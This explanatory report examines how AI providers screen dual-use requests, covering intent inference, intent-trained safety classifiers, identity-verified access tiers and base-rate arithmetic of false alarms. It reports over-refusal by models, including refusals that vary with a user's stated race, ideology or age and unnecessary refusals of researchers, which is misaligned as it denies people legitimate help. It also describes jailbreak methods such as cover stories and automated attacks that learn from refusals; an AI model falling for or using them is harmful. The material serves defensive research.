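Language models estimate what their users are like without being told to, and these estimates affect what the models refuse. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as education and whether the user was seeking the truth. They then trained a method for compressing the model's internal state into 128 numbers. Using those numbers, a second copy of the model could give the same answers without seeing the conversation.

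The researchers could also edit these numbers and put them back. When they changed the intent that a model attributed to the user, its refusals changed, even though the request stayed the same. However, the edits also affected other attributes. In Llama-3.1-8B, they changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute and 37% of its answers about others. Some of the effect on refusals may therefore come from something other than intent.

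Holmov and colleagues also found a difference between what users state and what models infer. They trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal state after users had stated facts about themselves. These classifiers scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the same facts. A model's estimate therefore seems to draw on more than the user's description. But the researchers measured what the models inferred about users, and had no record of who the users were.

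### Asking a model for the likely purpose

A provider can have a model write down an estimate of the user's intent before anything else happens. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* with a "user intent analyser", a prompted model (GPT-4.1-mini in most of the experiments) that reads the request and the full conversation history. It labels the intent malicious or benign, gives its reasons and names the topic in a few words. The system takes several votes, and if neither label leads by at least two, it sends the request back to the analyser with the competing reasons.

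Repeated votes help when a model wavers between answers. They don't help when a good cover story fools the model every time.

The researchers tested the analyser alone as an input filter that refused whatever it labelled malicious. They used two automated attacks: DAGR, which rewrites single prompts, and X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation. Averaged over four collections of harmful requests, the filter cut DAGR's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini from 87% to 55%, and X-Teaming's from 91% to 66%. In a larger test on 3,817 requests with a different target model, GPT-OSS, it cut X-Teaming's success rate only from 88.7% to 86.6%.

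Replacing the analyser, a very small model called GPT-4.1-nano, with the more capable GPT-5 reduced the success rate of attacks on the complete system only from 21% to 19%. Perhaps the disguised prompts contained too little evidence of intent for a more capable model to detect, though the other parts of the system may have hidden some of the improvement.

Refusals also help the attacker. Of 100 automated attacks the team studied that eventually got past an input filter, only 12% succeeded on the first attempt, but 80% had succeeded by the fourth and all of them by the fifth, because the attacking program used each refusal to improve its next prompt. The complete system therefore replaces refusals with fake answers that look harmful but contain nothing useful, so that the attacking program stops.

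This makes the analyser's mistakes worse for legitimate users. If it misjudges the vaccine researcher, she may get convincing nonsense with no warning, much as she would from the system that distorts flagged prompts. Zhao and colleagues report almost no loss on a general instruction-following test, but that test doesn't measure how often the analyser would misjudge a researcher in a sensitive field.

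A related method, *SAID* (2025), has the model reduce a prompt to its core intents, then adds a fixed safety instruction to each one and checks whether the model refuses. If any intent triggers a refusal, the system rejects the whole request. This is a sensible way to find a harmful request buried in a long story. But a pasted article contains many of its authors' aims, and if the model extracts one of those and refuses it, the system rejects the student's request for a summary.

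### Training on written descriptions of intent

Ferrao and colleagues had people write estimates of users' intent and trained classifiers on them. They started from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with safety labels, and picked prompts to which a group of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then described each user's intent in one sentence and rated the harm on a four-point scale. After the researchers removed unusable entries, the dataset, AIMS, had 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

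The annotators had to infer the user's intent from the prompt alone. They mainly described the immediate aim, which is the output the prompt was meant to get. This makes the annotations more consistent, but it also means the copied message must get the same description as the student's.

Even with this rule, annotators often disagreed about whether a prompt was safe or harmful. Agreement between two annotators was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Moderate agreement is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen difficult prompts, but a provider would need estimates of intent for this sort of prompt.

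The simplest training method teaches a model to write the intent first and the harm label second. On two validation sets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.750 after this training and 0.668 after training on labels alone. The scores are F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

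The best method uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, an intent and a label, and gets the reward

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{label}} \times R_{\text{length}} \times R_{\text{intent}}.$$

A wrong label makes the whole reward zero. For the last term, another language model judges whether the intent matches the human description. That judge agreed with an expert on 74% of 100 sampled comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 80%.

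| Classifier | Average F1 on five safety tests |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted only | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to write intent and label | 0.792 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing safety classifier | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted only | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for the label | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for the label and the intent | 0.836 |

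A small model trained on 1,275 prompts beat much larger systems. Rewarding faithful intents added only 0.018 to its score, but the version without that reward also had to write an intent before its label, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of writing an intent.

On two of the test sets, about two thirds of the mistakes made by the simplest method's model were harmful prompts that it called safe. The intent it wrote down often matched the prompt's cover story. The more advanced methods corrected many of these mistakes, but about 30% of the errors persisted with every method, especially on dual-use requests and prompts with deceptive framing.

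Training can also make a model less sensitive to framing. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) presents harmful and harmless requests in the same styles during training, so that the style gives no clue to the right decision. One version of the method made a model safer and reduced its unnecessary refusals on a standard test from 25.7% to 17.4%. The other defences reproduced in the paper increased unnecessary refusals whenever they improved safety. Someone who trains a screener for reintroduction should probably include pasted articles in both the harmful and the harmless examples. If only the harmful examples contain them, the screener may learn to refuse anyone who pastes a long text.

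### Changing only the purpose

Most safety tests compare harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones, so a model can do well by reacting to the topic. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) hold the task fixed. Each of their 115 sets has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for 805 prompts. For example, the three versions might be requests to explain how a common door lock works for a locksmith's training course, with no reason given, and to get into a neighbour's flat.

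The researchers began with unsafe prompts from an existing collection. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced each prompt to a neutral summary and assigned it to one of seven kinds of harm and one of six types of task. GPT-5.4 then wrote the three versions, and Claude checked that each had the right intent and that they matched in specificity and difficulty. Four computer science students reviewed the sets and judged that 97.8% of the dual-use prompts had both a harmless and a harmful use.

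Claude also graded the replies of 20 models. For each reply, $S$ is 1 if it is safe and 0 if not, and $H$ is its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The utility of a reply is $S \times H$, so an unsafe reply gets nothing however helpful it is. A second measure, triplet safety, is the share of sets for which a model is safe on all three versions:

$$\text{triplet safety} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^{\text{benign}}\, S_i^{\text{dual-use}}\, S_i^{\text{malicious}}.$$

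GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so it was more consistent when the purpose changed.

| Model | Utility, all versions | Utility, dual-use version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Average of 20 models | 0.42 | 0.48 |

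The figures for all versions are better than they look. If a refusal counts as unhelpful, a model that helped fully with the benign and dual-use versions and refused the malicious one would score only about 0.67. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the prompts.

The dual-use scores are probably too generous. Claude rated the harm in dual-use replies 0.71 points lower than human annotators did, on a scale from 0 to 3. The comparison covered replies from only one model, but it suggests that some unsafe replies were counted as safe.

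Small changes in the wording of a dual-use prompt often changed whether the reply was safe, even though the meaning stayed the same. On average, models gave safe replies to all five wordings in 53% of sets, unsafe replies to all five in 21%, and a mix in the remaining 25%. An attacker who can try several phrasings will find some that get unsafe replies.

The researchers also showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of reply would be appropriate. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often correctly answered that they should limit their help, although they hadn't done so in their original replies. This is a reason to estimate intent in a separate step, as Zhao and colleagues do.

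One of the six types of task is "transformation", in which the user supplies content and asks the model to summarise, translate, label or otherwise change it. This comes closest to reintroduction, and the student's request is an example. But the benchmark tested models that had not had the relevant knowledge removed, and the grades don't separate harmful detail the user supplied from detail the model added. A user who pastes a passage may also ask for an explanation or for help with something that went wrong. Uppaal and colleagues found much lower triplet safety on those types of task than on requests for a plan or procedure.

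### When the user makes the purpose up

These methods infer a user's intent entirely from clues the user provides. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the security company Irregular, make this a central argument of *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three models refused one and complied with the other. They argue that a stated purpose is unreliable because malicious users can hide their real one, which generally can't be determined from the request alone. They had experts rate requests by their technical substance and ignore the stated intent.

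A model that changes its answer because of the introduction is inconsistent by this standard, but it may be doing what it should by the standard of Uppaal and colleagues. Both views are partly right, because an admission of harmful intent is better evidence than a claim of innocent intent. Few people falsely claim to be planning a crime, but anyone can claim to be a student. OpenSafeIntent would count the person who copies the student's message as a benign user and give full marks to a model that helped him fully.

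Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. Let $x$ be everything the user has written, $H$ the possibility that the user intends harm, and $L$ the possibility that the purpose is legitimate. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(L \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid H)}{P(x \mid L)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(L)}.$$

Reading the text changes the odds only if harmful and legitimate users would write it with different probabilities. If they are equally likely to write it, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

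Suppose one in 10,000 people who paste a certain passage intends harm. Half of those reveal their intent in what they write, and the other half write exactly as legitimate users do. A screen that inferred intent as well as the text allows would stop the first half, leaving about one harmful user in 20,000. To stop any of the others, it would have to refuse legitimate users as well.

Linder and colleagues keep one weak clue to intent, which is how often legitimate users make similar requests. Malicious requests tend to be unusual, but the researchers point out that many legitimate tasks are rare too. The clue would work badly for specialised science, where a vaccine researcher may be one of a few people in the world with a reason to paste a particular paper.

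### What inference still catches

Some users state a harmful aim or reveal it in a careless follow-up question. A screener that ignored such evidence would answer someone who had just named a victim, because the passage and the task looked harmless. The share of harmful users who are this careless is unknown, and the automated attacks in these experiments can't be used to estimate it because their designers built them to avoid detection.

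Imitating a legitimate user also limits what someone can ask for. Someone who copies the student's message gets the summary the student would get. If he then asks the model to supply a missing detail or work out why a step failed, his request no longer fits the coursework. He could pose as a vaccine researcher instead, but without the training he would find it harder to keep that up through follow-up questions. The beginners who would gain most from a model's explanations may therefore be the least convincing impostors. They could ask another chatbot to write their messages, but none of these experiments measured how much that would help.

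Providers should give inferred intent more weight when it suggests harm than when it suggests innocence. Clear evidence of malice is a good reason to refuse a request they would otherwise answer. An innocent-sounding explanation should never be enough to get a user material that the provider would refuse to a stranger. That would require evidence from outside the chat, such as a confirmed credential. Even careful annotators often disagree about ambiguous requests, so in those cases an estimate of harmful intent might justify a more limited answer or a human review, but not treating the user as a criminal.

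## Screening by verified facts about the user

A provider can use an outside source to distinguish between two people who write identical messages. If a university confirms that the vaccine researcher works there, the provider has a reason to treat her request differently from a word-for-word copy sent by someone without that confirmation.

### Three kinds of user characteristic

A verified attribute is a fact about the user that someone else has confirmed, such as a name on a passport, a post at a university or a certificate in biosafety. Recorded behaviour is what the provider has logged about an account, such as its age and past requests. A guessed trait is what a model infers from how the user writes, for example that they are probably young, foreign or conservative.

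Verified facts about a user are the hardest to fake, because the user has to deceive or steal from an outside body as well as the provider. The user also knows what the provider asked for and can correct a mistake. But screening by these facts is fair only if people with a legitimate need can get the required credential.

The provider observes recorded behaviour directly, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's claims. However, the record is tied to an account rather than a person, and someone planning harm can behave well for months. Users' records do at least depend on their own actions, though a virologist's ordinary history may look worse than that of someone who has deliberately asked only for recipes.

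Guessed traits are the least reliable and least fair basis for screening. The guess is often wrong, and the user may never learn that the model made it. Even a correct guess about someone's age or politics is almost no evidence of whether they work in a laboratory. A user's age is verified if it comes from an identity document, but not if the model infers it from their slang.

### Refusals that change with apparent identity

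Models already respond to traits like these. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), researchers gave models the same text fragments to complete and varied the user's stated identity. They found 706 fragments that a model completed for some identities and refused for others. Random variation between runs could explain some of these mixed results, but for these fragments, refusal rates for users described as Black and users described as white differed by far more than chance would explain (z = 11.32).

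*Framing the Narrative* (2026) paired political questions with short biographies of the user. In Meta's Llama models, refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, and by 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. The models refused the same question more often when the biography suggested the user was conservative. Most refusals concerned a few topics, such as Gaza and abortion, and the models rarely refused questions about healthcare or gun control.

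Two studies from 2025 used invented personas. One of them, *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured refusals on harmless tasks, such as judging whether a text is offensive. The average refusal rate was 14.68% when the prompt included a persona and much lower when it didn't. Models also differed in which personas they refused. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

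*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) tested models by having them fill in a survey about abortion stigma as 627 different people. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once in three attempts for 60% of the personas aged 15 to 18, compared with 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. It also refused for 42.6% of very religious personas and 7.8% of somewhat religious ones, a difference that is harder to defend than some extra caution with minors. The other models in the study never refused.

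None of these experiments involved real users or dangerous science, but they show that a trait irrelevant to a request can change the answer. A screener for pasted virology papers could have the same fault without it showing in the average false positive rate. A provider can test for this by submitting the same passage and question under many different profiles and comparing the decisions.

### Detecting first and checking the user second

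In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to use verified attributes instead. They consider a model that has proved capable in a dual-use field. Removing the capability may be impossible, or may drive away too many legitimate customers, such as security professionals who use the model to find and patch flaws. Training the model to refuse malicious requests is unreliable because attackers can pose as legitimate users.

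They therefore suggest that the provider try to detect every request for the dual-use capability, whatever its apparent purpose. The provider would then decide separately who gets an answer. It could use a classifier trained to judge intent, or require authorization, in which the user proves, for example, that they are a certified cybersecurity expert.

Detection is easier when a separate check verifies who the user is. The detector has to recognise virology, but it doesn't have to tell a vaccine researcher from an impostor. Its false alarms also do less damage if they lead to an identity check instead of an immediate refusal. To catch prompts that reintroduce removed knowledge, the detector would have to count the material in the prompt as part of the request.

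In 2024, Reuel and colleagues described authorization schemes of this sort as hypothetical and asked for demonstrations.

### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul worked out such a scheme in more detail in 2025. In it, the provider refuses ambiguous requests by default, and users unlock categories of knowledge by verifying facts about themselves.

Experts in each field would define the categories. They could begin with existing risk lists, such as the biosafety levels that laboratories use, and break each broad subject into smaller pieces of knowledge. They would then rate each piece by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar by listing precursors as well as weapons. He concedes that some harmful tasks may consist entirely of pieces that ordinary scientists need.

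Each category has its own level of verification. His example comes from the biology of pathogens.

| Risk | Example of the content | What the user has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | Identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

For moderate risks, the provider could use a commercial identity service or ORCID, an international register of researchers. Wybitul puts the one-time cost at under $2 per user, although his reference list gives $2 as the starting price of one commercial service. This difference hardly matters, because checking biosafety certificates from dozens of countries would probably cost much more, and he gives no estimate for that.

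The system then has to classify what the model writes. Wybitul considers three designs:

- The provider trains separate models with different knowledge and sends each user to the one they may use. This is robust, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models.
- One model has a small add-on module for each restricted category, and the rest of the model has unlearned that category. When a module activates, the system looks up the user's permissions and stops the model if the user lacks the right one. A user who somehow kept the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it.
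- A separate classifier reads the output, as Anthropic's does.

Nobody had tested any of the designs for sorting text into risk categories when he wrote, and the second was entirely theoretical.

A user who pastes in the restricted knowledge doesn't need the module that contains it. The module might still activate because the subject is familiar, but a user who prevented that would no longer lose access to the knowledge. Separate models have the same weakness, since the model without virology knowledge can read a virology paper in the prompt. Of these designs, a classifier suits reintroduction best because it can check the text wherever the knowledge came from, although Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit classifiers that are less capable than the model.

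The system's response depends on the risk and on how confident the classifier is. If the classifier is confident that the output belongs to a restricted category, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would give them access to the answer. If the classifier is uncertain, the model can write the answer while the system logs more detail and runs an extra safety review before the user receives the answer. The provider could also tighten the limits on accounts that repeatedly break the rules.

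### How many people this would affect

If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, users who verify can get answers they couldn't get before, and everyone else is no worse off. Requiring verification for questions that the model now answers freely does create a burden, which Wybitul estimates for the extreme case where every query related to pathogens requires verification.

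Wybitul used the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of a million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. It groups the conversations by topic and gives each topic's share of the total. He took the most detailed topics and kept those whose descriptions contained word fragments such as "virus", "genom", "immune" or "infect". To avoid false matches, he dropped any that also contained fragments such as "agric" or "nutri". The remaining topics made up 0.85% of the conversations. A similar search for any kind of biology gave 2.98%.

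Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper limit on the inconvenience, because a real system would restrict far less. The search was broad, since one of its fragments, "neuro", matches many topics unrelated to pathogens. But the search would miss questions about pathogens filed under topics with other names, and the free and Pro versions probably under-represent drug companies and large laboratories.

The check also affects users unevenly, which an average over all users doesn't show. Most people would never trigger it, but a virologist would trigger it immediately. Verifying once and carrying on is much better for her than repeated refusals, but if she can't verify, she loses access to the model for nearly all her work.

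### A restricted database for trusted users

Verification can also determine which documents a model receives. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge out of a hosted model's weights and storing it in a restricted database. When a trusted user asks a question, the system would fetch the relevant documents and add them to the prompt. Everyone else would use the same model without them.

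A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that is in neither the weights nor the prompt. If the permission check runs outside the model, a user can't open the database by telling the model a cover story. The provider needs only one model with this design, whereas Wybitul's first design needs dozens. The provider can also withdraw someone's access immediately and keep a record of which documents each account opened.

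However, trusted users might get worse help than an unfiltered model would give them. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' open-book questions came with one abstract that contained the answer, but a research problem may require many documents and background that the model never learned.

Restricting access to the database also doesn't stop an untrusted user from pasting in their own copy of a paper, which the model can read just as well. Circuit breaking impaired this kind of reading in the experiments, but a provider that used it would need a second version of the model, without circuit breaking, to read the database for trusted users. Removed knowledge can also reach the model through web search, and a trusted user can copy a document and pass it on.

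A provider with such a database would therefore still have to screen what other users paste in. The simplest consistent rule would be to require the same permission for discussing a pasted passage as for opening the equivalent document in the database. Otherwise, users could avoid the check by finding the paper themselves.

*BioTIER* (2026) presents a set of biological requests for testing when models refuse, and proposes combining removal with verification. Developers would remove one class of content from the training data and refuse requests for it from everyone except researchers who test the filtering. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could access a second class, subject to tighter limits on content about especially dangerous agents. Under this plan, even a vaccine researcher with good credentials couldn't get help with a pasted passage from the first class.

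### What developers run in late 2026

The access programs that OpenAI and Anthropic describe mostly relax the safeguards for approved users. They don't add removed knowledge back from a database.

OpenAI's largest program of this kind is Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems. Many of them had been getting frequent refusals from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*).

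GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* that at launch the model helped with defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but blocked requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Only a small group of testers had access to its full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

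By late November, OpenAI had set these rules for Daybreak:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
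| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Approval takes effect only once an administrator enables it and the user or their software turns it on for a request. Some safeguards remain even then. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. The last criterion has little to do with trustworthiness and probably favours large organisations.

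Anthropic has released the same model under two names since June 2026, starting with *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. At that time, Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. The successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, arrived in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls them two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and users need approval through one of two verification programs, one for each field.

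Fable 5.1 passes questions about life-science research to one of Anthropic's Opus models rather than simply refusing them, and does the same with some cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. This resembles Wybitul's graduated responses. It may limit reintroduction less than it limits ordinary questions, because the second model presumably receives the user's passage too and can read it. Anthropic also reports that its newest biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions than the first version did. That helps students and patients more than it helps the vaccine researcher, whose questions count as research.

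Working with the US government, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its life-science program by September. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, but the company planned to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

OpenAI has several programs for biology. It offers its general models to organisations that can prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). A specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, has been open since April to selected companies that do legitimate research and have strong security (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). In May, OpenAI extended access to vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access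 Program* that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for researchers with beneficial aims.

Google DeepMind is further behind. It was looking to provide trusted access to its Gemini models through its work with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

In July, *BioTIER* said nobody had yet systematically deployed verification by institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity. The programs since then have narrowed that gap, but each company sets its own conditions, and approval from one doesn't carry over to another. Outsiders also have little evidence about how risky the less restricted versions of models are. GovAI, a research institute, notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that evaluations of biological risk have mostly covered the standard versions and have covered trusted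 access less consistently.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

A stolen login for a verified account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, because verified accounts have weaker safeguards. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to share or resell their access. Its API accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer organisation has registered, so a stolen key should be useless elsewhere. Organisations with biology access must report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. That limits prolonged misuse, but someone who already has a passage on the removed topic and lacks one detail may need only a few minutes of access.

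A credential shows who an account belongs to, but a sudden change in the account's recorded requests may mean that someone else is using it. If someone starts sending virology papers at night from a plant scientist's account, the provider could ask the user to verify again.

Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. A biosafety certificate is evidence of someone's training, but not of what they plan to do with an answer. OpenAI's terms for biology make the organisation partly responsible. It must have channels for reporting misconduct, review who has access, and name a person to watch for insider threats. The terms require background checks only where appropriate. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI in research, recommends tying access to verified users and purposes, but warns that people can get around access controls and that human review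 may become perfunctory.

Verification still discourages insiders, because they know the provider can trace requests to them. Wybitul sees deterrence and a record for later investigations as the main benefits of simple identity checks. A junior employee with a valid account and little training would gain more from the model than an expert would, so an organisation should probably give access to named people rather than all its staff.

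### Privacy and people without institutions

The record that deters insiders also puts other users at risk of surveillance and leaks. To limit this risk, Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse usage without exposing individuals. The risk is greater when users supply their own material, because the provider may then store an unpublished manuscript with its author's verified name. Approval for Daybreak doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from retaining data.

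Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers store this data on cloud servers they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects customers from Anthropic, but it leaves an organisation to investigate its own staff. A small laboratory may do that badly, or have only one person who could do it, and that person could be the insider. An identity check can expose less than a log of conversations. An outside body could confirm that a user holds a certificate without passing on the user's name, though the provider would then need that body's help to trace misuse.

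Most of the programs for biology admit organisations, which leaves out retired scientists, independent researchers and many people outside rich countries. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes a wider group that includes hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories working with dangerous materials at the margins of the usual safety rules, with harmless or unclear intentions. These people are among those who most need safety advice. If a hobbyist pastes in a protocol and asks which steps could hurt someone, a refusal may make an accident more likely.

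Wybitul suggests that providers work with authorities in each region and offer manual approval to researchers who can't get the usual certificates. Manual approval would be slower than an automatic check and cost far more than $2. Providers could also give unverified users safety advice about material they paste in, as long as the advice doesn't make the dangerous parts easier to carry out. They shouldn't treat a missing credential as evidence of bad intent, because most people without a biosafety certificate have never needed one.

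## Combining the signals and choosing a response

Most people who paste a virology paper into a chatbot have an ordinary reason, whether or not they hold a certificate. Screening is therefore hard even when the screener is accurate, because a small error rate across millions of legitimate requests produces far more false alarms than there are attackers.

### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its content screener catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. These numbers and the calculations below that use them are illustrative.

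| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,950,000 |

Write $\pi$ for the share of requests that are malicious, $r$ for the share of those that the screener catches, and $f$ for the share of legitimate requests that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged requests that are malicious is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{95}{95 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.19\%,$$

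or about one in 530. Catching the last five attackers would raise this only to 0.20%. To make half the alarms true, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 100,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits them. Even at 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's later classifiers would have refused, fewer than 2% of the alarms in this example would be true.

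Tests of real detectors show the same effect at much higher rates of attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines programs that detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector with a seemingly good AUC of 0.88 raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks and its threshold was set to catch about 80% of them. It also flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult, the category a virologist's requests would fall into.

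*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to important decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. A provider could try this by screening only prompts that contain a specialised passage. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests did, including all the malicious ones, and the false positive rate stayed at 0.5%, about 16% of alarms would be true. But the rate would probably be higher among these prompts. If they had produced nearly all of the original 50,000 false alarms, ignoring the other requests would save computation but leave the alarms about as unreliable as before.

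### Multiplying the evidence

The provider can do better by adding evidence from the conversation and the account. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal from a malicious user divided by its probability from a legitimate one. The content flag has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.005 = 190. Odds $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

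| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Content flag | 190 | 0.0019 | 0.19% |
| Suspicious conversation | 20 | 0.038 | 3.7% |
| Suspicious account record | 30 | 1.14 | 53% |

Three signals that are weak or unreliable alone can therefore, when combined, make a flagged request more likely than not to be malicious, even though malicious requests are very rare. But requiring all three means missing more attacks. Suppose the conversation signal appears in 60% of malicious requests and 3% of legitimate ones, and the account signal in 60% and 2%. Requiring all three signals would then flag about 34 malicious requests and 30 legitimate ones. The provider would wrongly suspect 30 people instead of 50,000, but it would miss 66 attackers instead of 5.

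Ratios can also be below 1. If a verified university position were 20 times less common among malicious users than among legitimate ones, it would bring the 53% back down to about 5%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Among legitimate users, for instance, a content flag must not make a suspicious conversation any more likely. This is often false. A vaccine researcher's pasted paper may trigger the content flag, and the same paper may make her conversation look as if it is moving towards dangerous topics. The second signal then mostly repeats the first. What belongs in the calculation is the ratio for the conversation among requests that the content screener has already flagged, and that ratio may be far smaller than 20. If it is 2, the final probability is

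$$\frac{0.0019 \times 2 \times 30}{1 + 0.0019 \times 2 \times 30} \approx 10\%,$$

so nine in ten of the people the provider suspects would be innocent.

The content, the conversation and the stated purpose all come from one person, so an attacker who copies a student's messages can fake all three at once. A provider that counts them as separate reassurances will trust him too much. The account record is harder to fake at short notice, but it isn't independent of the other signals either, because a virologist's past requests are also about viruses. Only facts that someone else confirms come from a separate source. A provider can avoid some of this double counting by measuring each new signal on requests that the earlier ones flagged, or by training one model to assess all the evidence together.

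### What each mistake costs

Whether a 3.7% chance of malice justifies a refusal depends on how bad it would be to help an attacker and how bad to turn away a researcher. If $p$ is the probability of malice, the expected cost of a response $a$ is

$$p \times C_{\text{malicious}}(a) + (1-p) \times C_{\text{legitimate}}(a).$$

Suppose refusing a legitimate user does 1 unit of harm and fully answering a malicious one does 1,000. A partial answer might do 0.3 units of harm to a legitimate user, who loses some detail, and still do 200 if the user is malicious. These numbers are invented too.

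| Evidence | Answer | Answer in part | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag considered (0.001%) | **0.01** | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Content flag (0.19%) | 1.9 | **0.68** | 1.00 |
| Content and conversation (3.7%) | 37 | 7.7 | **0.96** |

As the evidence mounts, the response with the lowest expected loss changes from a full answer to a partial one and then to a refusal. If the possible harm were ten times smaller, a full answer would have the lowest expected loss even after a content flag. A provider therefore can't use the same probability threshold for refusing on every subject.

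It can also pay for more evidence before deciding, by asking for verification or having a person review the request.

| Response | If the user is legitimate | If the user intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | No cost | Gets all the help |
| Answer in part | Loses some detail, perhaps without noticing | May still get the piece that was missing |
| Ask for verification | A short delay, or no help at all if she can't verify | Gets nothing without a real or stolen credential |
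| Human review | A longer delay, and a stranger reads her work | Gets help if he fools the reviewer |
| Refuse | Loses the help | Gets no help, but learns that the material is sensitive |

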